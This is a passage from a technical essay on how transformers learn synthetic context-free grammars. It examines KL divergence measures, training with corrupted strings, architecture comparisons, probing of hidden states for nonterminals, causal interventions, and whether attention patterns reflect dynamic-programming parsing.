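These frequencies, called marginals, don't measure how tokens at different positions depend on each other. Suppose a language consists of "a a" and "b b", each with probability one half. A model that picks both tokens by independent coin flips matches the marginals exactly, but half of its strings are ungrammatical. This is a serious weakness for a language whose difficulty lies in dependencies between distant tokens, and Allen-Zhu and Li call the comparison naive.

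Their better measure is the KL divergence between next-token distributions:

KL = (1/|S|) Σₓ 1/(len(x) + 1) Σᵢ Σₜ p\*(t | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × log [ p\*(t | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / p(t | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here S is a sample of 20,000 strings from the grammar, i runs over the positions in a string x, including the one just after its last token, and t runs over the terminals and the end marker. The true probabilities p\* are the ratios of prefix probabilities from the first section, and p is what the model predicts. This number can't be calculated from the training loss alone, because the loss is the grammar's own unpredictability plus the model's error, and separating the two requires knowing the grammar.

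These are the results for three ways of encoding position:

| Grammar | Absolute positions (original GPT-2) | Relative attention | Rotary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 0.00008 | 0.00011 | 0.00009 |
| cfg3i | 0.00024 | 0.00014 | 0.00028 |
| cfg3h | 0.00078 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 |
| cfg3g | 0.00450 | 0.00034 | 0.00047 |
| cfg3f | 0.00455 | 0.00043 | 0.00060 |

How the model encodes position makes little difference on the two easiest grammars. On cfg3f, the original design, which uses absolute positions, has more than ten times the divergence of relative attention. That gap is too large to blame on a single unlucky run, especially as cfg3g shows the same thing. A likely reason is that constituents of the same shape appear throughout the training windows. A network that uses distances can reuse what it learns about a constituent wherever it appears, while one with absolute positions must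 first compute the distances from pairs of position vectors. The smaller differences between relative and rotary positions are less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li describe relative attention as slightly more effective and rotary positions as much faster to train.

A divergence of 0.00455 looks negligible, but it is an average per token. A cfg3f string of median length involves 248 predictions (247 tokens and the end), so the divergence per string is roughly 1.13 for the original design and 0.11 for relative attention. These totals put a floor under accuracy. If a model generates valid strings with probability v, its divergence per string must be at least −log v, because all the probability it spends on invalid strings is missing from the valid ones. Turned round, v is at least e^(−KL) if the logarithms are natural. That guarantees about 90% valid strings with relative attention, but only about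 32% with absolute positions. (The true accuracies can be higher, since some of the divergence may come from misjudging the probabilities of valid strings.)

Averaging per token also makes it difficult to compare grammars. In Grammar A, the even-split model predicts a, b and the end of the string perfectly, so its 0.53 bits per string become 0.13 bits per prediction. Adding more predictable tokens to both strings would lower the figure further without improving the model. The two-layer model of the Penn Treebank grammar had a divergence just under 0.01 per token, about twice that of the original GPT-2 design on cfg3f. But the Penn Treebank grammar's strings are much shorter than cfg3f's, so the total is at most about 0.3 per string.

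### Prefixes with mistakes

KL divergence as defined here uses only prefixes of grammatical strings. If no grammatical string begins with a given prefix, the true next-token probabilities after it are undefined, because calculating them would require dividing by the prefix's probability, which is zero. A model could therefore match the grammar's distribution perfectly and still predict anything after such a prefix.

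Allen-Zhu and Li tested how models complete corrupted prefixes. They started with valid 50-token prefixes, in which each token had a 15% chance of being replaced by a random terminal. On average, a third of the replacements left the token unchanged, so about five tokens per prefix were wrong. The model then completed the corrupted prefix, and its completion counted as correct if it was a valid continuation of the original prefix. Models trained only on grammatical strings succeeded about 30% of the time.

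Next they trained models on data with mistakes in it. In one version, each token in a damaged string had a 15% chance of being replaced by a random terminal. In another, each of the lowest-level nonterminals had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one before it produced its tokens. In the third, each had a 5% chance of being replaced by a particular other nonterminal, the same one every time. Success on corrupted prefixes rose to about 79%, 82% and 60%, respectively. Damaging a tenth of the training strings was enough. Random nonterminal errors helped as much as random token errors, even though the test prefixes had only token errors, so the models hadn't simply learned to undo one kind of error.

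However, the models achieved these figures only at low temperature. At temperature 1 they showed what Allen-Zhu and Li call a "mode switch", mostly continuing correctly after a correct prefix but always making more mistakes after a corrupted one. With no prefix, the share of faulty strings they generated was close to the share in their training data.

A model that has simply learned its training distribution would behave in the same way, without the special mechanism the name suggests. Suppose half the training strings are clean and the other half are damaged, with each token in a damaged string having a 10% chance of being wrong. A damaged string has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of having no errors in its first 50 tokens, so after a clean prefix of that length, the rest of the string is almost certain to be clean. After a prefix with an error, the string must be damaged, and the chance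 of another 200 tokens without an error is less than one in a billion. The training distribution therefore accounts for the "always" in the result.

The same arithmetic explains why a low temperature helps. Where the grammar allows only one next token, that token has a 90% chance of appearing in a damaged string, and the two wrong ones have 5% each. Temperature 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales, which nearly eliminates the wrong tokens. This works even when every training string is damaged. Consistent with this, Allen-Zhu and Li found that success hardly depended on the share of damaged strings.

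Sampling at low temperature distorts the distribution. At temperature 0.1, a perfect model of Grammar A would generate "a b c" about 3.5 billion times as often as "a b d", instead of nine times as often. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that training data should include some errors. They also say that models such as Llama and GPT-3 tend to continue ungrammatical prompts ungrammatically at high temperatures, but they give no measurements for those models. Their experiments on synthetic strings support a narrower conclusion, that some exposure to errors helps a model recover from similar errors at low temperature.

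### Rare events

The cfg3 grammars also leave out a difficulty found in English, which has many words and constructions that are individually rare but collectively common. Every complete cfg3f string is extremely improbable, but each rule used to generate it is chosen from three or four equally probable ones.

An error on a single rare event barely increases KL divergence. If a token has a true probability of one in a thousand and a model gives it half that, with the other probabilities scaled up in proportion, the divergence at that point is only about 0.0002, less than half of the best model's average on cfg3f.

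Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, built a grammar with a realistic vocabulary. They started from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books and used a procedure that splits broad categories into finer ones, which increased the number of nonterminals from 96 to 718. The grammar has about 2.5 million rules, of which 2.2 million produce individual words. They generated 7.5 million sentences from it and trained small transformers with 8 layers and 10 to 16 million parameters.

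They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 100 tokens. Because they had the grammar, they could also compute the lowest perplexity any model could reach. This requires prefix probabilities for causal models and, for masked models, the inside-outside calculation for a hidden token, which they derived at about the same time as Zhao and colleagues.

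| Training method | Lowest possible perplexity | Best model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 63.9 | 71.1 (DeBERTa) | 11% |
| Causal | 183.1 | 192.8 (GPT-2) | 5% |

The masked task is easier, but the causal models came closer to their optimum. They also kept improving with more data, while the masked models stopped improving at around 500,000 training sentences. An excess of 5% corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.05 per token, about eleven times that of the original GPT-2 design on cfg3f. This difference doesn't show that the parsing is harder, because these models were smaller, saw far less text, and had to learn probabilities for thousands of words instead of three symbols.

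The "exact" lower bounds have two practical limits. The prefix parser was so slow on this grammar that the causal results use only 1,100 token probabilities. Jumelet and Zuidema also kept only sentences of 6 to 25 tokens, so their corpus doesn't quite follow the grammar's own distribution.

Their results are less informative about the rarest words than the size of the grammar suggests. They replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times in the training data with an "unknown" marker, which reduced the vocabulary from 54,497 words to 23,921, and skipped the replaced words in the evaluation. The averages also hide large differences among the remaining words. The masked model's predictions for punctuation and pronouns were close to the grammar's from early in training, while other parts of speech took longer.

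*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) examines improbable sequences, again using artificial languages with known probabilities. The transformers and recurrent networks it tested gave grammatical sequences too little probability. Some shortfall is unavoidable, because the average log ratio between the true and the predicted probability is the KL divergence, which can't be negative. The main finding is that the shortfall was greater for rarer sequences. The networks gave too much of the missing probability to rare sequences that the researchers had altered to make them ungrammatical.

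Breaking the divergence into parts is one way to avoid misleading averages. For finite automata, which are simpler than context-free grammars, *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) derives a version that isolates the error at a chosen symbol, state or transition. *Unraveling Syntax* similarly splits the divergence across the parts of a context-free grammar.

### Comparing architectures

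Since 2025, researchers have also used the cfg3 grammars to benchmark new architectures. The largest comparison is in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, which uses cfg3f and the longer cfg3j and cfg3k as one of five synthetic tasks. Besides transformers, it tests three "linear" models, GLA, Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size state instead of attending to all of them. It reports both accuracy and KL divergence, and the architectures compare the same way on both measures.

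Without modifications, a transformer with rotary positions did best on the grammars. Allen-Zhu then added what he calls Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a learned weighted sum of that vector and the three before it. These layers increase the parameter count of a model the size of GPT-2 small by less than half a percent. A transformer with no position signal scored close to zero without Canon layers but matched the linear models with them. When every architecture had Canon layers, a transformer that used rotary positions in a quarter of its dimensions did best, and the others were roughly tied.

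Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet already contain a similar short-range component. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2 fell to the level of GLA, and Gated DeltaNet's performance on the grammars collapsed. Some of these newer designs' apparent advantage therefore came from mixing neighboring tokens and had little to do with their more elaborate memory.

Even the improved transformer struggled with cfg3k. Allen-Zhu estimates that Canon layers let a transformer handle grammars about twice as hard, measuring difficulty by the running time of a parser, which grows with the cube of string length. This estimate is rough at best, because string length predicted difficulty poorly among the original cfg3 grammars.

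All the models trained for the same 100,000 steps, and each score is the best of four learning rates. Allen-Zhu therefore interprets the differences in score as differences in learning speed, and says a failure here doesn't mean an architecture could never learn the grammar. The same caution applies to the earlier comparison of absolute and relative positions, which also used a fixed number of steps. He reports that early results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on real text, show the same trends, and *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) studies Canon layers at that scale.

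Other papers have used the grammars for narrower purposes. *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) trained 12-layer models on 20 million cfg3f strings to study tokenization and found that combining input tokens of several lengths was highly effective. It scored the models by the share of their strings that were grammatical, which doesn't show whether the better tokenization also improved the models' probabilities. *JEPA-Reasoner* (2025) uses a similar grammar, with strings of 600 to 700 symbols, to compare how well different model designs withstand wrong tokens. In English, the damage depends heavily on which word is wrong, and a grammar with three symbols that look interchangeable largely avoids that problem.

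## Reading nonterminal symbols from hidden states

A model with a very small KL divergence assigns almost the same probabilities as the grammar, but it might do so without representing any constituents, as a counter can for Grammar B. Researchers therefore use probes to read nonterminals from the model's hidden states and count how often the probes are right on new strings.

Saying that hidden states "encode" a nonterminal can mean several things. The weakest is that some function of the hidden states, however complicated, gives the right label. In cfg3f, the string nearly always determines the tree, so a CKY parser could recover the tree from hidden states that merely preserve the tokens. Such hidden states would therefore encode the nonterminals in this weak sense.

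A stronger claim is that the label is linearly readable, meaning that each label has a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states, and the correct label scores highest. Later layers can use linearly readable information without recomputing it, because queries, keys, values and feed-forward networks all begin with weighted sums of this kind.

One can also claim that the information is stored at a particular position, such as the last token of a constituent. This matters because a parser has to be able to find the intermediate results it stores. Finally, one can claim that the model uses the information. Reading hidden states can't establish this, so one has to change the stored label and check whether the predictions change as the grammar requires.

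### How the probe works

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their probe to predict, for every token and every level of the tree, the nonterminal above the token and whether a constituent of that level ends there. Suppose the tokens 1 2 1 1 in cfg3f come from the nonterminal 8 (1 2) followed by the nonterminal 9 (1 1). The labels at the lowest level are then 8, 8, 9, 9, and constituents end at the second and fourth tokens. The labels alone wouldn't be enough to recover the tree, because two 9s in a row would look like one long 9.

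In a full window of tokens, the last layer's hidden states contain 393,216 numbers. A plain linear probe would need a separate weight for each of these numbers, for every position and label it predicts. Allen-Zhu and Li made this manageable by dividing the probe into 16 heads. Each head r has a linear function f_r, which turns any hidden state into a score for each nonterminal, and a set of weights w, which determine how much the scores from position k count toward the prediction at position i:

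G_i(x) = Σ_r Σ_k w(r, i → k) × f_r(E_k(x))

Here E_k(x) is the hidden state at position k for the string x. The formula resembles attention, and the weights are again positive and add up to 1 within each head. But they depend only on the two positions, not the string, so the probe gives position 103 the same weight when predicting the label at position 100 in every string of the same length. This keeps the probe linear. Ordinary attention would let it compare hidden states to find the end of a constituent, so it might do some of the parsing itself.

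They trained the probe on 1.8 million fresh strings and tested it on others. It is linear but not small, since the vectors that determine its position weights have about 8 million parameters. (*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* used the same kind of probe on the same grammars in 2024, with only 51,200 training strings.)

Two restricted versions of the probe test where the information is. In the first, all weights are zero except at k = i, so the probe reads only the hidden state of token i. In the second, it can also read the hidden states of the two neighboring tokens.

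### Results on cfg3f

These are the percentages of labels that the unrestricted probe got right on cfg3f. Level 6 is just above the tokens and level 2 is just below the root.

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT, relative attention | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT, fixed uniform attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
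| DeBERTa (masked) | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The untrained network has random parameters, so its scores show how much a probe can extract when the language model has learned nothing. Each level has three labels, and at level 4 the probe does only moderately better than chance on the untrained network. At level 2 it gets 68.6%, which is surprisingly high for the level that should be hardest.

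The grammar's rules for the root explain this. They are root → 20 21, root → 20 19 21, root → 21 19 19 and root → 20 20. Three of the four begin with 20, so 20 is a good guess for any token near the start. If sister constituents were equally long, knowing only how far along the string a token was and whether the root had two or three children would be enough to label about 70% of tokens correctly. The length of the string gives a rough idea of the number of children. The baseline for the 93.5% with relative attention is therefore about 70%, not 33%. The middle levels, where training raises the score by up to 50 points, are better evidence that the network has learned to represent nonterminals.

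The scores for constituent ends need even more care. At level 2, the probe reached 99.8% with relative attention and 99.7% with absolute positions, but the untrained network already scored 99.4% because ends are rare near the root. A cfg3f string has 2.5 constituents at level 2 on average, and one of them always ends at the last token. A probe that marked only the last token would therefore make about 1.5 mistakes in 250 tokens, which is 99.4% accuracy. Training still removed around two thirds of the errors when it raised the score to 99.8%, but its effect is much easier to see at level 5, where ends are common and accuracy rose from 85.6% to 98.8%.

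In the network with fixed uniform attention, each head averages over a set number of recent tokens, from 1 to 255, whatever those tokens are. Its KL divergence on cfg3f was more than twice that of the network with relative attention, yet the probe recovered nonterminal labels from its hidden states equally well. A network can therefore make nonterminals linearly readable without using the content of the string to choose where to attend, so these probe scores alone don't show that attention heads look up stored constituents.

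### Causal and masked models

Allen-Zhu and Li resized DeBERTa, a version of BERT with relative attention, to match GPT-2 small. It did better than the causal models at levels 4 and 5 but much worse near the root. They explain that a masked model can usually work out a masked token by matching patterns in perhaps 20 surrounding tokens, so it has little need for the large constituents.

This is plausible for cfg3f, but their conclusion that masked models don't learn nonterminals near the root very well is too broad. The probe read DeBERTa's level-2 labels with 100% accuracy on cfg3h and 99.9% on cfg3b. The problem appeared only on the two hardest grammars (accuracy on cfg3g was 90.5%). It could be due as much to the difficulty of those grammars for this particular model and training run as to a general limit of masked training.

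In a causal model, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so in Grammar A the state at the b is identical in "a b c" and "a b d". Any probe that reads only this state, linear or not, must make the same prediction for both strings. The best prediction is X, which is right 90% of the time. A probe can reach 100% one token later, when the model has read the c or d. With a masked model that can see the final token, a probe could reach 100% at the b itself.

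The state at the b shouldn't contain a definite label, because the model has to give both c and d their correct probabilities. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives the general principle that a transformer minimizing next-token loss has to represent the probabilities of everything that might follow. In Grammar A, c can only follow X, so the probability of c equals the probability of X. A probe at the b should therefore find a 90/10 split.

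The results of the restricted probes on cfg3f are consistent with this. Allen-Zhu and Li could read a constituent's label from the causal models' hidden states at its last token or that token's immediate neighbors. At the start of a constituent this is often impossible, because the tokens that determine the label haven't appeared yet. Access to the right-hand neighbor helps with endings like the b in Grammar A, although cfg3f sometimes requires more than one further token. A parser would also have to detect where constituents end, so they tested this separately and found that the ends could also be read from nearby states.

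DeBERTa's hidden states at constituent ends did not contain the labels near the root. But the end of a constituent matters mainly for a causal model, because it is the first position where the whole constituent is visible. DeBERTa has access to context on both sides, so it could store the label anywhere.

### Layers and word categories

Allen-Zhu and Li also applied the probe to each of the 12 layers. Labels close to the tokens were readable in early layers, and those near the root only in later ones. Labels also became readable in this order during training. One would expect this order from a network that builds large constituents out of small ones, but any method that gradually combines information from wider stretches of text would probably produce it too, so it isn't evidence for a specific parsing algorithm.

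Token embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to tokens before the first layer, already contain some information about categories. One of the paper's implicit grammars, which use random tokens in place of terminals, had 300 tokens, each able to stand for one, two or all three terminals. During training, the network learned similar embeddings for tokens that could stand for the same terminals, in effect sorting its vocabulary into word classes without being given labels.

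A token's embedding is the same wherever the token appears. If the token can stand for only one terminal, the embedding is enough to identify that terminal, but if it can stand for two, identifying the right one also requires context. A good probe score could therefore come from the tokens' identities alone.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this problem. They trained a probe to predict the parts of speech of English words from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one every time the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

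A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have memorized most of its answers. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, didn't help.

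*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the remedy for overly powerful probes. But selectivity also depends on the hidden states. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which also makes the control task easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its probe looked unselective because it scored 74% on the control task, but the paper's other tests found it the most selective of the probes compared. The paper disputes the assumption that hidden states can't contain the random labels and that control accuracy must therefore come from the probe alone.

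Hewitt and Liang's original control task can't work for cfg3f. The grammar has three terminals, so the probe would have only three labels to memorize. It would score 100% on the control task, so selectivity could never be above zero.

Position is the more serious shortcut in these grammars, as the level-2 results showed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models' reasoning by adapting the control task to test for position. One version gives every hidden state at a given position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe that relies on position alone does equally well on the real and shuffled labels. Probes for two language models beat the shuffled control by 0.26 and 0.28 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe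 scores 1. The same control on cfg3f would show how much of the 93.5% at level 2 depends on more than position.

Unlike a control task, a comparison with an untrained network shows whether training has made the labels easier to read. For the middle levels of cfg3f, training clearly has. Neither method shows whether the model uses the labels.

### Changing the hidden states

I think *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) overstates Allen-Zhu and Li's probing results when it describes them as showing that transformers simulate a dynamic program. The probe's targets cover only constituents in the finished tree, whereas a dynamic program's chart also contains partial parses that the finished tree doesn't use, such as Y over "a b" in "a b c". The probing experiments also didn't change any hidden states. Probing and tests of behavior are still the two most common methods even among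 140 papers on internal mechanisms covered by *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) trained two-layer transformers on three probabilistic grammars, then trained sparse autoencoders on their hidden states. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Some features matched the grammar well. In a simple English grammar, one was active only on adjectives. In a grammar of arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, another was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the string.

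They then fixed these features at chosen values while the model generated text. Forcing the expression feature to its maximum did not change how many expressions the model wrote, although it should have if the model relied on that feature. For prompts that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, the model wrote exactly those numbers whether the feature was at its lowest value, at zero or at its highest. Changing the adjective feature had no visible effect either.

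Menon and colleagues next added a term to the autoencoder's training that rewards features with predictable effects on the output. Changing an adjective feature trained this way shifted the output as expected, toward the nouns that must follow adjectives in this grammar. But large changes to the feature also made much of the output ungrammatical. The method produced such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, which have the same options for the next word wherever they occur. It produced none for brackets or arithmetic, which require keeping track of the structure so far.

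A feature or probe can also fail to affect the output because it points in the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied this in a four-layer transformer trained on a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states from left to right and emits a token at each step. It has no nested constituents, but the correct belief about the hidden state and the correct next prediction are both known exactly, as in a PCFG. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Along each main direction of variation in the hidden states, the probe's weight is

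weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, zero for ordinary least squares. Without a penalty, a direction with covariance 1 and variance 10 gets a weight of 0.1, while one with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.001 gets a weight of 1. The probe leans on a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. With λ/n = 1, the weights become about 0.09 and 0.001.

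The ordinary probe's squared error in reading the model's beliefs was about forty times smaller than the ridge probe's. But when Emneby and colleagues moved hidden states along the ordinary probe's directions, the model's predictions barely changed. Moving them along the ridge probe's directions changed the predictions mostly as the theory required, and the remaining error was about a hundred times smaller. The researchers used the results of these interventions to choose λ. The more accurate probe was therefore worse at identifying what the model uses. Allen-Zhu and Li's probe has a different loss and a mild penalty on its weights, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but it could have the same problem even with a high score.

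Other interventions have had clear effects. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) reports that linear probes could read the number of open brackets from transformers trained on bracket strings, and that the probes scored close to chance on a control task. In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) removed the main direction that such a probe had found, and the share of sequences the model got right fell to nearly zero. The model evidently needs information in that direction, but it is less certain that this information is bracket depth, because removing a direction can also destroy other information that shares it. A more specific test would raise the stored depth by one and check whether the model adds exactly one closing bracket.

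The bracket count can be a small part of what a hidden state contains, so some caution is warranted here. A different transformer trained on bracket strings mostly stored the string itself. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that the exact sequence of brackets so far explained about 97% of the variation in that model's hidden states, while the count explained at most 42%.

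*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes a test closer to the kind needed for a grammar. Its transformers learned from data in which one hidden cause influences several visible tokens, much as a nonterminal determines its children. When the experimenters shifted the model's belief about the cause after it had seen one of these tokens, its predictions for the cause and the other tokens changed together, as Bayes's rule prescribes. The equivalent test for Grammar A would be to lower the belief in X after "a b" from 0.9 to 0.5 and check that the probability of c also falls to 0.5. A full grammar is harder to test because it has many such causes nested inside one another.

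In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used strings from PCFGs in which the last symbol of every rule is a terminal that counts as the "parent" of the rule's other symbols. The model read a string and then answered a question about one parent–child pair, whose members could be far apart. The researchers changed the token that the question was about, which made the correct answer much less likely. They then restored a single hidden state from the original string, at the position of the answer token and at the input to the second layer. In transformers, this largely restored the correct answer. The first layer had therefore already moved information about one token to the position of its partner in the tree, and the second layer used it. However, the training loss counted only the answers to these questions, so training directly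 rewarded learning parent–child relations. Training a model only to predict the next token of cfg3f does not directly reward this.

No published study appears to have run the corresponding test on cfg3f. It would take the hidden state at the end of an 8, replace the part that encodes the label with the same part from a 9, and compare the new predictions with the grammar's probabilities for a string that had a 9 there. The test would have to leave the tokens' identities intact, so a model that reparsed the tokens in later layers could ignore the new label.

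## Do attention patterns show dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that their trained transformers "largely mimic dynamic programming". They base this on the probes, which found constituent labels in the hidden states, and on attention patterns, in which tokens at the end of one constituent tend to attend to tokens at the end of another. How strongly this evidence supports their conclusion depends on what a network has to do to count as running a dynamic program.

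### What the claim could mean

A network that does dynamic programming must at least produce the same outputs as a dynamic program. But matching outputs aren't enough to show how a network works, as the counter for Grammar B showed. The network might also store the same quantities, such as chart entries for both X and Y after "a b" in Grammar A, and it might combine them in the same order, from short spans to long ones.

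The strongest claim is that the transformer's computation has the same causal structure as a chart parser's. A chart parser computes the entry for each constituent from the entries for its parts, and larger constituents depend on those parts only through that entry. Changing the entry would therefore change the entries for larger constituents built on it.

Matching an algorithm's outputs is a tougher test when the test strings differ from the training strings, because a network that had only memorized its training strings would fail it. In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) used a grammar whose parse tree always has the same shape, with each symbol splitting in two over four rounds to give 16 tokens. This fixed shape reduces the inside-outside algorithm to belief propagation, a simpler procedure that passes probabilities up the tree and back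 down. They trained networks to name the root symbol on data without the long-range dependencies, then tested them on the full data. The networks were exactly as accurate as belief propagation that assumed those dependencies were still missing, even though a method with the correct assumptions would have scored higher. Networks trained to fill in masked tokens also stayed close to belief propagation on strings of random symbols, although with more scatter.

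There is also some evidence about the order of combination. The masked networks had four layers, one for each level of the tree, and their average attention maps showed blocks of tokens that grew wider from layer to layer. Probes could recover a token's ancestors up to roughly the tree level matching the layer. But with a fixed tree, the network can always combine the same positions and never has to determine where a constituent ends. Textbook belief propagation would also need eight steps, four up the tree and four down. Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed an idealized four-layer transformer that gets the same answers with a different recursion but uses more memory. They say it isn't an exact explanation of the trained networks.

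### The argument from constituent ends

In cfg3f, constituent boundaries vary from string to string, so a network has to find them. For example, in the tokens 1 2 1 2, each 1 2 can be an 8, and the rule 11 → 8 8 joins the two 8s into an 11. If the network stores each constituent's label near its last token, the first 8's label is at the second token and the second 8's label is at the fourth, where the 11 also ends. To work out the 11, the network has to move the first label to the fourth token, which only attention can do.

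Allen-Zhu and Li's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network stores the label of a constituent near its last token.
2. To combine two neighboring constituents, it has to read the end of the first from the end of the second.
3. Trained networks do attend from constituent ends to the nearest earlier ends, more than distance alone would predict.
4. The network's flow of information therefore resembles that of a dynamic program.

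The example covers parsing, but a causal model also has to predict what comes next, which requires the second recurrence from the first section. Suppose an 11 can begin after token i, and the next two tokens form an 8. Then another 8 can follow, by the same rule 11 → 8 8. To predict this at token i + 2, the network needs to know that an 11 could begin after token i, and this information is available at token i, where the previous constituent ended. So this recurrence also requires attention to a nearby end, but usually that of a constituent at a different level. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the version with probabilities has a similar pattern of reads.

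Together, the two recurrences predict attention between neighboring constituent ends at almost any pair of levels, and Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern. But the prediction is loose, because a general preference for recent constituent ends would produce the same pattern even if the network never combined two labels by a rule.

### Subtracting the effect of distance

Most of the attention in these networks depends on how far apart two tokens are, even in the original GPT-2 design, which receives only absolute positions. Some heads concentrate on the last few tokens and others spread their attention over long stretches. The ends of neighboring constituents are often close together, so they would receive a lot of attention even if the network did not use constituents.

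To correct for this, Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted an average for each layer and head:

residual(j → i) = attention(j → i) − average attention between tokens that are j − i positions apart

If a head gives an average weight of 0.04 to the token five positions back, and in one case gives it 0.07, the residual is 0.03. The residuals at each distance average zero by construction, so some have to be positive, and their location is what matters.

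The attention weights were largest where the earlier token was the end of a constituent, and fell off sharply one or two tokens to either side. They were larger still when the later token was also an end, and among pairs of ends they were largest for the nearest pairs. The fall-off was less sharp around the later token, which Allen-Zhu and Li suggest is because the network often needs a few more tokens to detect that a constituent has ended. Different layers showed the pattern for different levels of the tree, so the overall averages combine layers that seem to do different jobs.

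However, constituent ends differ from other positions in their tokens as well as their distances. Of the six rules for 8 and 9 in cfg3f, four end in the token 1. If the six rules are equally common, 67% of the final tokens they produce are 1s, compared with 44% of the other tokens. A head that attended more to 1s would therefore have positive residuals at constituent ends even if it had no information about constituents. Such a preference can't easily explain why the nearest ends get the most attention at a given distance, but it could inflate the other results. Comparing ends with other positions that hold the same tokens would remove the problem.

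The averages also show only a tendency across many pairs of tokens. This is evidence for the third premise, but it doesn't show whether a network used a particular read to form a particular constituent, so it isn't evidence for the causal steps of a dynamic program.

### The answer and the work

The first premise has a different weakness. The probes looked only for constituents in the finished tree, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the "backbone" of the computation. They point out that a dynamic program doesn't need every chart entry, and that the backbone is enough to show that a string is grammatical.

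That is true once the tree is known. But a chart parser computes the discarded entries, like the one for Y in "a b c", while it is finding the tree. Any method that found the right tree would end up with the backbone, whether or not it kept a chart, so a probe that found the discarded entries would be better evidence of a chart.

The second premise, too, is consistent with methods other than dynamic programming. A greedy parser also has to combine neighboring constituents, though it would make too many mistakes on cfg3f to explain the models' accuracy. A parser that kept only the few most probable analyses might be accurate enough, and it would need to read from the same positions.

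Allen-Zhu and Li say that identifying the exact dynamic program a transformer has learned is nearly impossible, because there are exponentially many ways to write one. A parser can check the possible splits of each span in any order. A string of four tokens allows 24 combinations of these orders, and a string of ten allows about 7 × 10⁶³. There are also many ways to break a rule with three symbols into shorter rules. If all of these variants count as dynamic programming, failing to find any particular one is no evidence against the claim that the transformer has learned dynamic programming.

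The claim is still testable, because most of these programs differ only in details that don't affect the chart, such as the order in which they check the splits of a span. Every version has to compute the parts of a constituent before the whole and reuse the stored results, so a network that didn't reuse them would not be running any of these programs.

Later papers have sometimes stated the conclusion more strongly than the evidence allows. Parley and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li, together with Zhao and colleagues, for the claim that transformers "approximately implement the inside algorithm", but Allen-Zhu and Li tested for labels and boundaries, not for inside probabilities. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* is more cautious. Its discussion refers to "some form of parallel parsing" and warns that a network may fail to learn a function it could in principle express.

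### Networks with fixed attention

The hardest evidence to fit into the argument comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's own experiments. They trained two networks whose attention weights don't depend on the content of the string, so neither can direct its attention to constituent ends. GPT_pos learns how much weight to give each distance. GPT_uni, the network from the previous section, uses fixed uniform attention, with eight heads per layer that have windows of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 tokens.

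These are their KL divergences per token, next to those of two ordinary networks:

| Grammar | Original GPT-2 | Relative attention | GPT_pos | GPT_uni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 0.00008 | 0.00011 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| cfg3h | 0.00078 | 0.00023 | 0.00027 | 0.00036 |
| cfg3g | 0.00450 | 0.00034 | 0.00058 | 0.00069 |
| cfg3f | 0.00455 | 0.00043 | 0.00093 | 0.00112 |
| cfg3e2 | 0.00031 | 0.00025 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |

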